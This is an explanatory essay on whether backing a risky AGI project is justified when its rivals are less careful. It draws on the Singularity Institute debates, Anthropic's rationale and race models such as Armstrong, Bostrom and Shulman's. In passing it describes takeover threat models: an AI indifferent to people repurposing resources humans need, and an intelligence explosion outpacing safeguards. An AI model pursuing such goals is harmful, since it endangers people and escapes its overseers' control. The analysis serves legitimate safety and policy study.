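# Should anyone support a risky AGI project because its competitors are less careful? The expected-value argument and the low prior on small teams

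## What is the argument, and what is the objection?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some people trying to build it believe it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A common reason they give for going ahead is that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. Donors, investors, job applicants and governments hear the same argument when they decide whether to support such a project. One of the oldest objections is that a small team is very unlikely to build AGI before everyone else, so supporting it changes very little.

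Here, the supported project is the one someone is deciding whether to back, and its rivals are the other projects that might build AGI first. A safe outcome is one in which somebody builds AGI and no catastrophe follows. Older texts usually call a system that leads to a safe outcome "Friendly AI" and its opposite "unfriendly AI".

### From the Singularity Institute to Anthropic

The argument developed around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI or SI), a small American non-profit that hoped to build safe AGI itself. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). At first they wanted to speed AI up because they assumed that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more moral. Around 2003 they turned to making it safe, according to a timeline in the comments on Wei Dai's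 *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Wei Dai had argued against the Institute's plan since 2004. Yudkowsky summed up the plan in a video that went online in 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2008 he had debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, and their collected debate opens with Hanson's essay "Fund UberTool?". The most persistent critic was Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. His *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) sets out the full case against funding it. The Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

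Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is the best-known user of the argument today. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as a $1 trillion public company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reported that Anthropic's managers think powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and that safety-focused developers should therefore stay at the frontier and not cede ground to less cautious rivals. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, joined the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI in calling for a slowdown in September 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock-market filing that it will not slow down alone. Amodei once argued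 the other side, in a phone call that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, defended his support for the Singularity Institute, and Amodei doubted that its ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what actually happened. Dung and a co-author, in *Against racing to AGI*, reject a national version of the argument. They use the name "AGI Racing" for the view that powerful nations and other major developers should, out of self-interest, build AGI before their competitors can.

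### The premises

In its general form the argument runs like this:

1. Somebody will probably build AGI, whether or not the supported project takes part.
2. AGI may end in catastrophe, whoever builds it.
3. The supported project is more careful than its rivals, so a safe outcome is more probable if it is first than if a rival is.
4. Support raises the project's chance of being first.
5. Support therefore has positive expected value, even if the project is itself dangerous.

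The Institute's staff gave reasons for most of this. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because AI promises large benefits and a large advantage over competitors. They did not claim to know when AGI would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, went a little further in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) and called machine superintelligence "probably inevitable".

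The danger behind the second premise, as Yudkowsky and colleagues saw it, was an AI indifferent to people. An AI pursuing almost any goal could find other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. The things people value are also a tiny part of what is possible so, in Karnofsky's summary of the Institute's view, a machine will have the wrong goals unless its makers take great care to give it the right ones.

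Care takes time, though, which is the basis for the third premise. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that the competitor most willing to give up safety measures for speed might win an AI arms race. They offered this as a reason for international cooperation, but it is also a reason to expect a winning rival to have been careless. The safety gap is the probability of a safe outcome if the supported project is first, minus the same probability if a rival is first.

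All of this gives great weight to being first, which makes sense only if the first AGI largely determines what happens afterwards. The Institute's staff thought it might, because they saw a possible "intelligence explosion", in which an AI that can do AI research improves itself faster than researchers and policymakers can put safeguards in place. If several groups reached AGI slowly and at about the same time, it would matter less who was first.

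The argument also depends on its first premise. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay, defending a version of the Institute's old plan, thought that no one should build AGI. But if someone was going to anyway, the commenter thought it might be correct to build it first, given a way to make it safe.

### What support is worth

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the supported project has a 60% chance of a safe outcome if it builds AGI first. The expected value of that project building AGI first is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

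Whether a 40% chance of catastrophe is a good reason not to support a project depends on what would happen without that support. Suppose a rival would then be first, with a 50% chance of a safe outcome. If a safe outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0, the expected value is 60 with the risky project and 50 with the rival, so the risky project is better by 10.

Support rarely decides a race outright, of course. Suppose instead that it lifts the project's chance of being first from 10% to 12%. The expected value with support is 0.12 × 60 + 0.88 × 50 = 51.2, and without it 0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 50 = 51. The support is worth 0.2. (These sums assume that AGI arrives either way, and that backing one project leaves the others exactly as careful as they were.)

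### The objection

Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the team is so small that support raises its chance of being first from one in a million to two in a million. The support doubles the team's chance but is worth only 0.00001, twenty thousand times less than before. Someone can therefore accept the first three premises and still see almost no value in supporting a small team.

The Institute was small. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011) that they spent about $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They were still laying the groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI, which they thought could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in 2010 that they were too small to do all the needed research. Muehlhauser conceded in 2013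 that few people gave a non-profit research organisation much chance of building AI first.

Karnofsky told the staff in that interview that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and its approach. By 2012 he also rejected the third premise, putting the chance of a bad outcome above 90% even for an AGI that its makers had carefully designed to be Friendly. But his doubts about the team did not depend on that objection. He wrote that even if he fully believed in the organisation's mission, he would be extremely wary of funding a group that seemed so poorly suited to its task.

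To estimate how likely a team is to succeed, one needs a prior, which is the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence specific to it. If 1,000 teams each announce that they will be first to AGI, at most one can be right, so someone who knows nothing else about them should give each a prior of no more than 1 in 1,000. One critic gave the Institute a prior as low as one in a billion. A prior comes from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and it is easy to choose a flattering one. Karnofsky pointed out that people tend to compare a new organisation with those whose accomplishments they already know, which tend to be the effective ones.

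Evidence can then raise the probability of a claim above its prior, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that a team with rare insight into AGI should be able to market a product in a harmless field along the way, such as a speech recognition program. Suppose 50% of the teams that really are ahead could show such a product, and 1% of the others could. The likelihood ratio would be 50% divided by 1%, or 50.

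Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two. In its odds form it is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 1 in 1,000 equals odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20, which is a probability of 4.8%. An outsider who saw the product should take the team much more seriously but still bet against it.

Some of the Institute's supporters accepted that its chances were poor but thought it worth funding because so much was at stake. MIRI's own case for its work rested on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. On that scale, even a 0.00001 probability of a safe outcome could be worth a great deal. Karnofsky called the appeal to a tiny chance a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff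 seems to oblige someone to hand over money. The Institute's staff told him that they did not make this appeal themselves, though others might make it on their behalf.

### Kinds of support, and two senses of "ahead"

The fourth premise covers several kinds of support that work in different ways, and money is the simplest. A gift of $100,000 would have covered about a fifth of the Singularity Institute's costs in 2011. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so the same gift would make no visible difference to it. A single donor may thus greatly help a small team that has almost no chance of building AGI first, but can hardly change the odds of a large company that has a real chance.

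Work is another kind of support, and a project can't always buy it. The Institute's staff liked to keep some money in reserve, partly so they could hire great people they came across.

Public endorsement brings a team money and recruits, and outsiders also treat it as evidence about the team. Karnofsky counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the Institute. Its staff responded by citing Thiel and Tallinn as endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the staff's ideas, found none, and become a donor.

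Governments can grant or withhold contracts, permits and light regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic had told investors its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action."

A team is "ahead" in capability if it is closer than its rivals to a working AGI, and "ahead" in safety if it knows more than they do about how to make one safe and takes more care to do so. The third premise requires a lead in safety, while the fourth requires the team to be ahead in capability, or at least close enough to the front for help to matter. A team can have one lead without the other. For example, another commenter on Wei Dai's essay guessed that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had seen the Institute as a safety organization and had expected it to fail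 to build powerful AI at all.

A team like that could still do good by giving its methods to whoever is ahead in capability, so a donor could back it without believing that it will ever be first. The Institute was open to either sharing its methods or building the AI itself, and its leaders disagreed about which to prefer. Yudkowsky usually spoke of the Institute, or something equivalent, building Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser hoped that this would not be necessary. When they revised the bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission statement that put research, public awareness and advice first, and then added that MIRI would build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary".

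## What should a risky project be compared with?

A project with a 40% chance of catastrophe is better than a rival with a 50% chance, but the same project looks reckless if nobody would otherwise build AGI. The two comparisons lead to different rules about which projects to support, so people can disagree about a project even when they agree on how dangerous it is.

Both rules came up in an early discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where supporters and critics of the Singularity Institute often argued.

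### The absolute rule

One commenter valued each outcome relative to the present. If a safe outcome would be as much better than the present as a catastrophe would be worse, the commenter would support only projects more likely to end safely than not. If the catastrophe would be a bigger change than the safe outcome, a project would need a higher chance of ending safely. With a safe outcome at +1,000 and a catastrophe at −4,000, the commenter called a project with a 51% chance of a safe outcome "a bad bet" and would support only one with a better than 80% chance.

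The 51% project is a bad bet on those numbers. Its expected value is 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 4,000 = −1,450, while leaving things as they are is worth 0.

To get the cutoff in general, write F for the value of a safe outcome, U for the value of a catastrophe and N for the value of a world in which nobody builds AGI. (F and U stand for "Friendly" and "unfriendly".) Let s be the project's chance of a safe outcome if it does build AGI. The project is better than no AGI when

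s × F + (1 − s) × U > N

Subtracting U from both sides and dividing by F − U gives

s > (N − U) / (F − U)

With the commenter's numbers, the required chance of success is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. If success is as much better than the present as catastrophe is worse, it is 50%. If success is worth +4,000 and catastrophe −1,000, it is 20%. This is the absolute rule, because the required chance does not depend on how good or bad the other projects are.

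If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe outcome 100, the cutoff is N%. Someone who thinks a world without AGI is worth 80 should want an 80% chance of a safe outcome before giving that world up.

People disagree widely about N, though. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) thought that the difference between friendly AI and no AI was big, but that the difference between friendly and unfriendly AI dwarfed it. If "dwarfed" means a hundred times as large, the cutoff is 99%. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself fairly soon without AGI would put N close to U, and almost any project would pass.

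### The relative rule

Someone soon replied that the commenter with the 80% cutoff had compared each project with the possibility that nobody builds AI, when the better comparison was with the possibility that one of the other projects does. On this view, the bar should be the average project, perhaps weighted by each project's probability of being first. Another reply was that one should not use a cutoff at all but take whichever option has the highest expected utility, and that "what we have now" was not one of the options. The original commenter conceded that the comparison with other projects was a good point and made the earlier comments more or less moot.

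The mathematics of this comparison is short. Let p be the supported project's chance of being first, and let r be the rivals' average chance of a safe outcome. If somebody will build AGI either way, the overall chance of a safe outcome is

p × s + (1 − p) × r

Now suppose support raises p by a small amount δ, which comes out of the rivals' chances. The overall chance of a safe outcome changes by δ × (s − r), and s − r is the safety gap. Turning a catastrophe into a safe outcome is worth F − U, so

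gain = δ × (s − r) × (F − U)

N drops out because the comparison no longer includes a world without AGI. F − U is always positive, so the sign of the gain depends only on the safety gap. This is the relative rule: a project deserves support if it is safer than the rivals it would displace. The severity of a catastrophe affects the size of the gain but not its sign.

The two rules can respond to higher stakes in opposite ways. If the 51% project's rivals are at 50% and support raises the project's chance of being first by 2 percentage points, the commenter's numbers make that support worth 0.02 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 1. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, at −4 million, a donor using the absolute rule would want a 99.98% chance of a safe outcome and be even surer that 51% was far too low, while a donor using the relative rule would find the support worth about 800 times as much as before.

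They can also disagree in the other direction. A project with an 85% chance of a safe outcome is above the 80% bar, but if its rivals average 90%, supporting it does harm. By the same arithmetic, it does good to hold back a project that is worse than its rivals. One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted this and wrote that any project below the bar "should be suppressed".

Weighting the average by each rival's chance of being first can change whether a project appears to improve safety. Suppose there are three rivals, A, B and C, and that if one of them is first, the chances that it is A, B or C are 60%, 30% and 10%. Their chances of a safe outcome are 60%, 40% and 20%. The plain average chance of a safe outcome is 40%, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 50%. A project with a 45% chance of a safe outcome beats the plain average but still makes the world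 less safe if it displaces these rivals in proportion to their chances of being first.

Even the weighted average can mislead, because supporting one project may not take equally from all its rivals. A project known for its caution may recruit mainly from another cautious project, since both want the same few people. Suppose all of the 2 points come from the 60% rival. A project at 55% is then 5 points safer than the average rival but 5 points less safe than the one it displaces. So the donor needs to know which rivals would lose from the support, which is harder to find out than who is in the race.

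### If support also makes AGI likelier or sooner

The relative rule takes it for granted that someone else would build AGI, which is a separate factual question. Support might instead lead the project to build AGI in a world where nobody would otherwise have done so. Let α be the probability that support adds in this way, and write c for the absolute cutoff, (N − U) / (F − U). In these extra cases the project replaces a world without AGI, so they count at s − c instead of s − r:

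gain = [δ × (s − r) + α × (s − c)] × (F − U)

This reduces to the relative rule when α is zero and to the absolute rule when δ is zero. When neither is zero, each comparison counts according to how often it is the right one. The stakes set c, so they can again decide whether support is good or bad.

Consider a project with a 70% chance of a safe outcome, rivals with a 50% chance, and support that shifts 2 points of the chance of being first from the rivals to the project. On the relative rule, support raises the overall chance of a safe outcome by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. With a cutoff of 80%, each point that support adds to the probability of AGI (α) cancels 0.1 points of that gain, so support does net harm only if it adds more than 4 points. With a cutoff of 99%, it does net harm if it adds more than about 1.4 points. If support leads a rival to build AGI that nobody would otherwise have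 built, the loss is larger, because the rival is 30 points below the 80% cutoff and the project is only 10 points below it.

Support can also bring AGI forward without making it more likely overall. People then have less time for safety research before AGI arrives. Suppose each extra year of research would raise every project's chance of a safe outcome by one percentage point, and support brings AGI forward by six months. Each project's chance would then fall by half a percentage point.

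That is enough to make support harmful in this example. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of being first without support and a 12% chance with it. Without support, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 0.10 × 70 + 0.90 × 50 = 52%. With support and no change in anyone's safety, it is 52.4%. With support and the half-point fall, it is 0.12 × 69.5 + 0.88 × 49.5 = 51.9%. The half point is lost whoever is first, but the 20-point safety gap matters only in the 2 cases in 100 where support changes which project is first. Support would cause the same loss if it made rivals less careful, even if AGI came no sooner.

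### Being the best project is not enough

Under the relative rule, a project can be worth supporting even if it will almost certainly end in catastrophe. A project with a 2% chance of a safe outcome would qualify if its rivals had a 1% chance.

Yudkowsky addresses this kind of reasoning in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He describes realizing in late 2002 that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they were coherent at all, would have led to disaster. He had made careful arguments for going ahead at full speed and had claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake. But he had not grasped that he "was not being graded on a curve" and that even the best available project could kill everyone.

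Yudkowsky suspected that other AGI researchers were making the same mistake. They would object that if a project slowed down to work on safety, others who cared nothing for safety would build AGI first. He had once said such things himself. He thought these researchers were frightened of losing to a rival but never quite felt that their own error could kill everyone. Looking back, he concluded that the only policy that could have saved him in his ignorance was refusing to go on until he positively knew it was safe. That is close to an absolute rule with a cutoff near 100% confidence in safety.

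These points show some limits of the relative rule, but they don't refute its arithmetic. If someone is bound to build AGI, a 2% chance of a safe outcome is still better than 1%.

The safety gap between a project and its rivals can't be larger than the project's own chance of a safe outcome. Karnofsky put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% even for an AGI designed with great care, so on that estimate the project's chance of a safe outcome is below 10%. Even if its rivals had no chance of a safe outcome, support that shifted 2 points of the chance of building AGI first from them to the project would add less than 0.2 points to the overall chance of a safe outcome. When every project's chance of a safe outcome is near zero, choosing among them matters much less than improving them. If the rivals are at 1% and the project is at 2%, the same 2-point shift adds 0.02 points. Raising every project's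 chance of a safe outcome by one point would add 1 point, fifty times as much.

Yudkowsky's story is also a reason to distrust a builder's own estimate of s. If a team thinks it has a 70% chance of a safe outcome when the true chance is 45%, it will believe it is 20 points better than rivals at 50%, but it is actually 5 points worse. A donor who trusts that estimate will make the world less safe by funding the team.

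Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments on the essay. Legg expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win. He also thought that anyone working on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Another commenter replied that reaching AGI faster was pointless unless you knew your plan led to a good outcome, and that outcompeting others mattered only if you could offer something better than they could. In the terms used above, Legg was worried about δ and the commenter about s − r. Both factors matter, because the gain is zero if either of them is zero.

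A team that kept to Yudkowsky's condition would never knowingly launch an unsafe AGI. If it wasn't ready in time, a rival would go first, just as if the team had never existed, provided that its work had not sped the rival up. Supporting the team would therefore be unlikely to do much harm, but if Legg was right, the team would also be unlikely to do much good by being first.

### How much safety to give up for speed

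Legg's objection leads to a choice that a project has to make for itself. Suppose a team can hold out for a complete theory of safety, which gives it a 10% chance of being first with an AGI that is certain to be safe. Or it can settle for imperfect measures, which give it a 40% chance of being first and, if it is first, a 40% chance of a safe outcome. The team's overall chance of being first with a safe AGI is then 10% with the complete theory and 16% with the imperfect measures, so the faster plan seems clearly better.

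But that sum leaves out the chance of a safe outcome if a rival wins. If that chance is r, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 0.10 + 0.90 × r with the complete theory and 0.16 + 0.60 × r with the faster plan. The two are equal when r is 20%. The faster plan is better when r is lower. At 5%, for example, it gives 19% against 14.5%. When r is above 20%, the complete theory is better, even though the team will usually lose.

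With rivals at 50%, as in the earlier examples, the complete theory gives 55%, the faster plan gives 46%, and staying out of the race gives 50%. The faster plan does worse than staying out because a 40% project mostly displaces rivals who are safer than it is. The case for trading safety for speed depends on believing that rivals are very dangerous, and in this example it isn't enough for them to be less safe than the faster plan. If rivals are at 30%, the team should still hold out for the complete theory.

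Real safety measures may not divide so neatly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also doubted that the future would be simply won or lost. If a partly successful project could lead to a partly good future, the calculation would have to include the value of that future too, and the break-even point would change.

### Spending the money on rivals' safety

A donor can also try to make the likely winners safer instead of trying to change who wins. If this raises the rivals' chance of a safe outcome by ε, the gain is (1 − p) × ε × (F − U), since it counts only when a rival is first. F − U is also a factor in the relative rule, so it cancels when comparing the two options. A donor who has already decided to spend the money on AGI safety can therefore choose between them without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be.

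In the earlier example, support for the 70% project added 0.4 points. The project had a 10% chance of being first, so the same money would do as much good if it raised rivals' chance of a safe outcome by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44 points. For a tiny team, a far smaller improvement among rivals would match the benefit of support. If support adds one in a million to the team's chance of being first, and the safety gap is still 20 points, the same money would do as much good by raising rivals' chance of a safe outcome by one in five million.

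The LessWrong user jimrandomh tried to estimate what such spending could achieve in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011). The model came out of an evening's brainstorming at a rationality workshop. It has one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, make the key discovery, and humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The task is then to convince as many researchers as possible. jimrandomh guessed that 100 good papers in the right journals would convince 30% of the field, that each paper would cost about $100,000 (a year of a graduate student's time, with overheads), and that the chance of anyone creating AI was 10%. The reduction in risk per dollar is

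(0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

jimrandomh put this at a little over two expected lives saved per dollar, counting only the 7 billion people then alive. That is a slip, as 7 billion times 3 × 10⁻⁹ is 21.

By this estimate, $10 million worth of papers would raise the chance of a safe outcome by 30 percentage points if AI does arrive. Under the relative rule, a donor backing a project with a 20-point safety gap would have to raise its chance of being first by 150 points to match that, which is impossible. jimrandomh was suspicious of so large a result and looked for factors the model had left out. Only a further penalty of at least a factor of a thousand would stop the papers from being an extraordinarily good deal, and jimrandomh couldn't find one.

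Commenters suggested several things to compare a risky project with. Yudkowsky thought the model had missed something basic, since worrying about safety doesn't make a researcher able to build a safe AGI. A safe design might need completely different methods, and the person who would otherwise have been first might not be good enough to find them. The most one could hope for might be to persuade that person to give up. Then the next in line would destroy the world instead, or the third if the second also gave up. He thought persuading academics would gain a little time, but only a team that solved the harder problem of designing a safe AGI could use that time to win. He wrote that if concern were enough, he would put practically all of his effort into public relations and academia.

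Another commenter objected to the random draw because safety and speed often conflict. The reckless are therefore more likely than the careful to be first, and a random draw from the field makes the winner look safer than it would be. If a newly convinced researcher slows down, some of that researcher's weight in the average, which is the chance of being first, shifts to an unconvinced rival. Convincing 30% of the field therefore raises r by less than 30 points, perhaps by much less. The same commenter pointed out that if safety were so easy that any concerned researcher could manage it, any group capable of building AGI would probably take the precautions anyway once it got close.

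These objections don't all favour backing a project instead. The commenter who criticized the random draw thought many of the same assumptions would also lead people to overestimate the Institute's own chances of building a safe AI. A small team that cares about safety still has to turn that concern into a working design, and being careful slows it down.

One participant in the thread thought the corrections could shrink jimrandomh's estimate by a factor of a hundred or more. At a hundred, $10 million buys 0.3 points of safety, so a project with a 20-point gap would have to raise its chance of being first by 1.5 points with the same money. It is hard to see which project could. An extra $10 million would make little difference to a company as large as Anthropic, and it might raise a very small team's chance from one in a million to two in a million. If the estimate shrank by a factor of a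 thousand, the project would need only 0.15 points, but even that seems like a lot to expect from either.

On these rough figures, spending on rivals' safety looks better than backing a favourite, even after heavy discounting. But the figures are guesses from 2011, and they describe the first hundred good papers on a subject that computer science journals had hardly touched. Those papers appeared long ago, and another hundred would convince far fewer people. If Yudkowsky was right that persuading one careless builder to stop only means the next one takes over, papers alone would not be enough, however many there were.

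The best answer to him in the thread was that mainstream researchers, once convinced, would start working on the safety problem themselves. Universities employed far more clever people than the Institute ever would, and already had the money to let them study whatever they found interesting. For similar reasons, jimrandomh thought a safety-conscious researcher would hand the whole project over to safety specialists and use whatever they had worked out by then, rather than just spend a few extra days on precautions before switching the machine on. That requires the specialists and their research to exist, and jimrandomh thought the number of specialists was not limited by money.

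## Does backing a careful project make its rivals less careful?

Starting a careful AGI project increases the number of AGI projects. Two people argued over this in the comments on *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, an early LessWrong post. One pointed out that if N projects might each end in catastrophe, a well-meant attempt would make it N + 1, and its builders' good intentions might not outweigh the added risk. The other replied that the newcomer's share of the risk shrinks as N grows, while its contribution to safety stays the same, or even grows if its work helps whichever project wins.

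Suppose each project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A second project raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, but an eleventh raises it only from 65.1% to 68.6%. So the reply is right that the added risk shrinks. But if the newcomer can do good only by being first, the benefit shrinks too, because one of eleven equal competitors has only a 1 in 11 chance of being first.

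A new project can offset the risk it adds by making the other projects slightly safer, because there are many of them. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 65.1%. An eleventh project with a 5% chance raises the total to 66.9%. If it also shares safety methods that cut every other project's risk to about 9.5%, the total falls back to about 65%.

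Whether a careful newcomer lowers the overall risk depends largely on whether a project that loses the race can still cause a catastrophe. If only the first AGI matters, a newcomer lowers the risk when it is safer than the rivals it displaces, as under the relative rule. If every project endangers the world, even a very careful newcomer adds some danger, unless it makes the others safer or keeps them from launching.

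The participant who replied also proposed a test, which assumes that AGI built without special care is almost certain to be fatal. A careful attempt then makes things worse only if its chance of failure is higher than the chance that someone else would build careless AGI in its absence. An attempt with a 60% chance of failure would pass if there were an 80% chance of someone else building AGI. But the test treats the attempt as a replacement for all the other projects, when it would actually be an additional one.

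These calculations also assume that supporting the project doesn't change how careful its rivals are. In the earlier example, the project has a 70% chance of a safe outcome and its rivals have a 50% chance. The benefit of support would disappear if the rivals responded by taking less care and their chance fell by about half a percentage point.

### Research that rivals can use

Wei Dai worried that research meant to make AGI safe could also help people build unsafe AGI. In a LessWrong exchange, Dai argued that encouraging open research on friendly AI would make unfriendly AI more likely to come first, leaving less time for other routes to a good outcome, such as making people more intelligent or copying human brains into computers (whole brain emulation).

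A commenter who favoured open research accepted that it might raise the danger in any given span of years, but judged it by the chance that nobody would ever build friendly AI. The commenter put that chance at about 95% if people did the research before brain emulation arrived and 97% if they didn't. On those guesses, the research raises the chance of eventual success from about 3% to 5%, even after counting the harm.

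Wei Dai agreed that the eventual chance of success mattered most, but thought the commenter had left out the other routes. The commenter conceded that if waiting for brain emulation or more intelligent people gave a much better chance, it would be right to sacrifice the first attempt to protect the second. But the commenter thought the chance of success was tiny with either. Someone else distrusted accepting short-term harm for long-term benefits, because the benefits were much harder to predict than the harm.

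One compromise was to publish openly at first and stop as the project got close to a working design. An open project would develop the theory faster and attract talented young mathematicians. There was almost no theory yet, so the time to stop seemed far off. Wei Dai objected that this assumed somebody would eventually try to build friendly AI. If people might decide not to try at all, it was no longer clear that research should be open even for now.

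### A model of teams that cut corners

Rivals may also change their behaviour because they are afraid of losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this, and much of the later work follows it. The model works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
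3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e.

The number e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

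Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

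(ε / µ) × s × e = ε / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. All the teams choose the same s, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and µ is also 1, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each of the five has less to lose by taking a risk because it probably wouldn't have won anyway, but cutting corners still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

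The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity helps because a team loses less when a rival wins. Knowledge makes things worse because teams can see when they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability neglects safety if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it is only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of s = 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety level just below 0.2, and would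 prefer a 20% chance of success to none. A donor who helps the runner-up close the gap would therefore make the winner more dangerous.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If capability matters far more than risk-taking (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

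All the teams in the paper's model are equally willing to cut corners. The paper doesn't cover the entry of a careful team, but its other assumptions are enough to calculate the effect. If a team that always takes every precaution joins two teams at µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, with no knowledge of capabilities, the original two lower their safety level s from 0.5 to 0.48, because the newcomer makes each of them slightly less likely to win. The newcomer's precautions handicap it so much that it wins only about 4% of the time. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 49.9%, because the original teams' extra recklessness almost cancels the benefit of the careful team sometimes winning.

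The result about information may depend on an unrealistic assumption, that the team with the highest score is certain to win. A team that knows the scores can then turn defeat into victory with a tiny cut in safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a LessWrong post from 2018, argues that this sudden jump causes the race to the bottom in a similar model. A commenter on the post thought the jump also explained the 2013 result. Real teams are unsure who will win, and coming second can still bring benefits, so the commenter doubted that a little more information would do harm.

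Later models support the commenter. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarizes a finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that publishing capabilities reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking away.

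### When a careful competitor calms its rivals

The LessWrong post also has a rule for when a developer should move effort from safety to speed. It should do so only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss of value if the other side wins

Suppose a rival of the supported project has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of a safe outcome if it wins. By speeding up, it could raise its chance of winning by a fifth, to 60%, but its chance of a safe outcome would fall by a tenth, to 45%. The proportional fall in safety is half the proportional rise in its chance of winning, so speeding up makes sense only if the rival expects a win by the other side to be worth less than half as much as its own.

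If a rival values the supported project's safe AGI at 80% of its own, whether it should speed up depends on how careful that project is. Suppose the project has a 20% chance of a safe outcome. Its win is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the rival, which is 68% less than the 0.5 the rival gets from its own win, so the rival should speed up. If the project has a 70% chance of a safe outcome, its win is worth 0.56, and the rival has no reason to speed up. But if the rival values the project's safe AGI at only 20% of its own, the loss is 72% even with a 70% chance of a safe outcome. A careful project can therefore give its rivals less reason to speed up if they believe it is careful and would be fairly happy to see it succeed.

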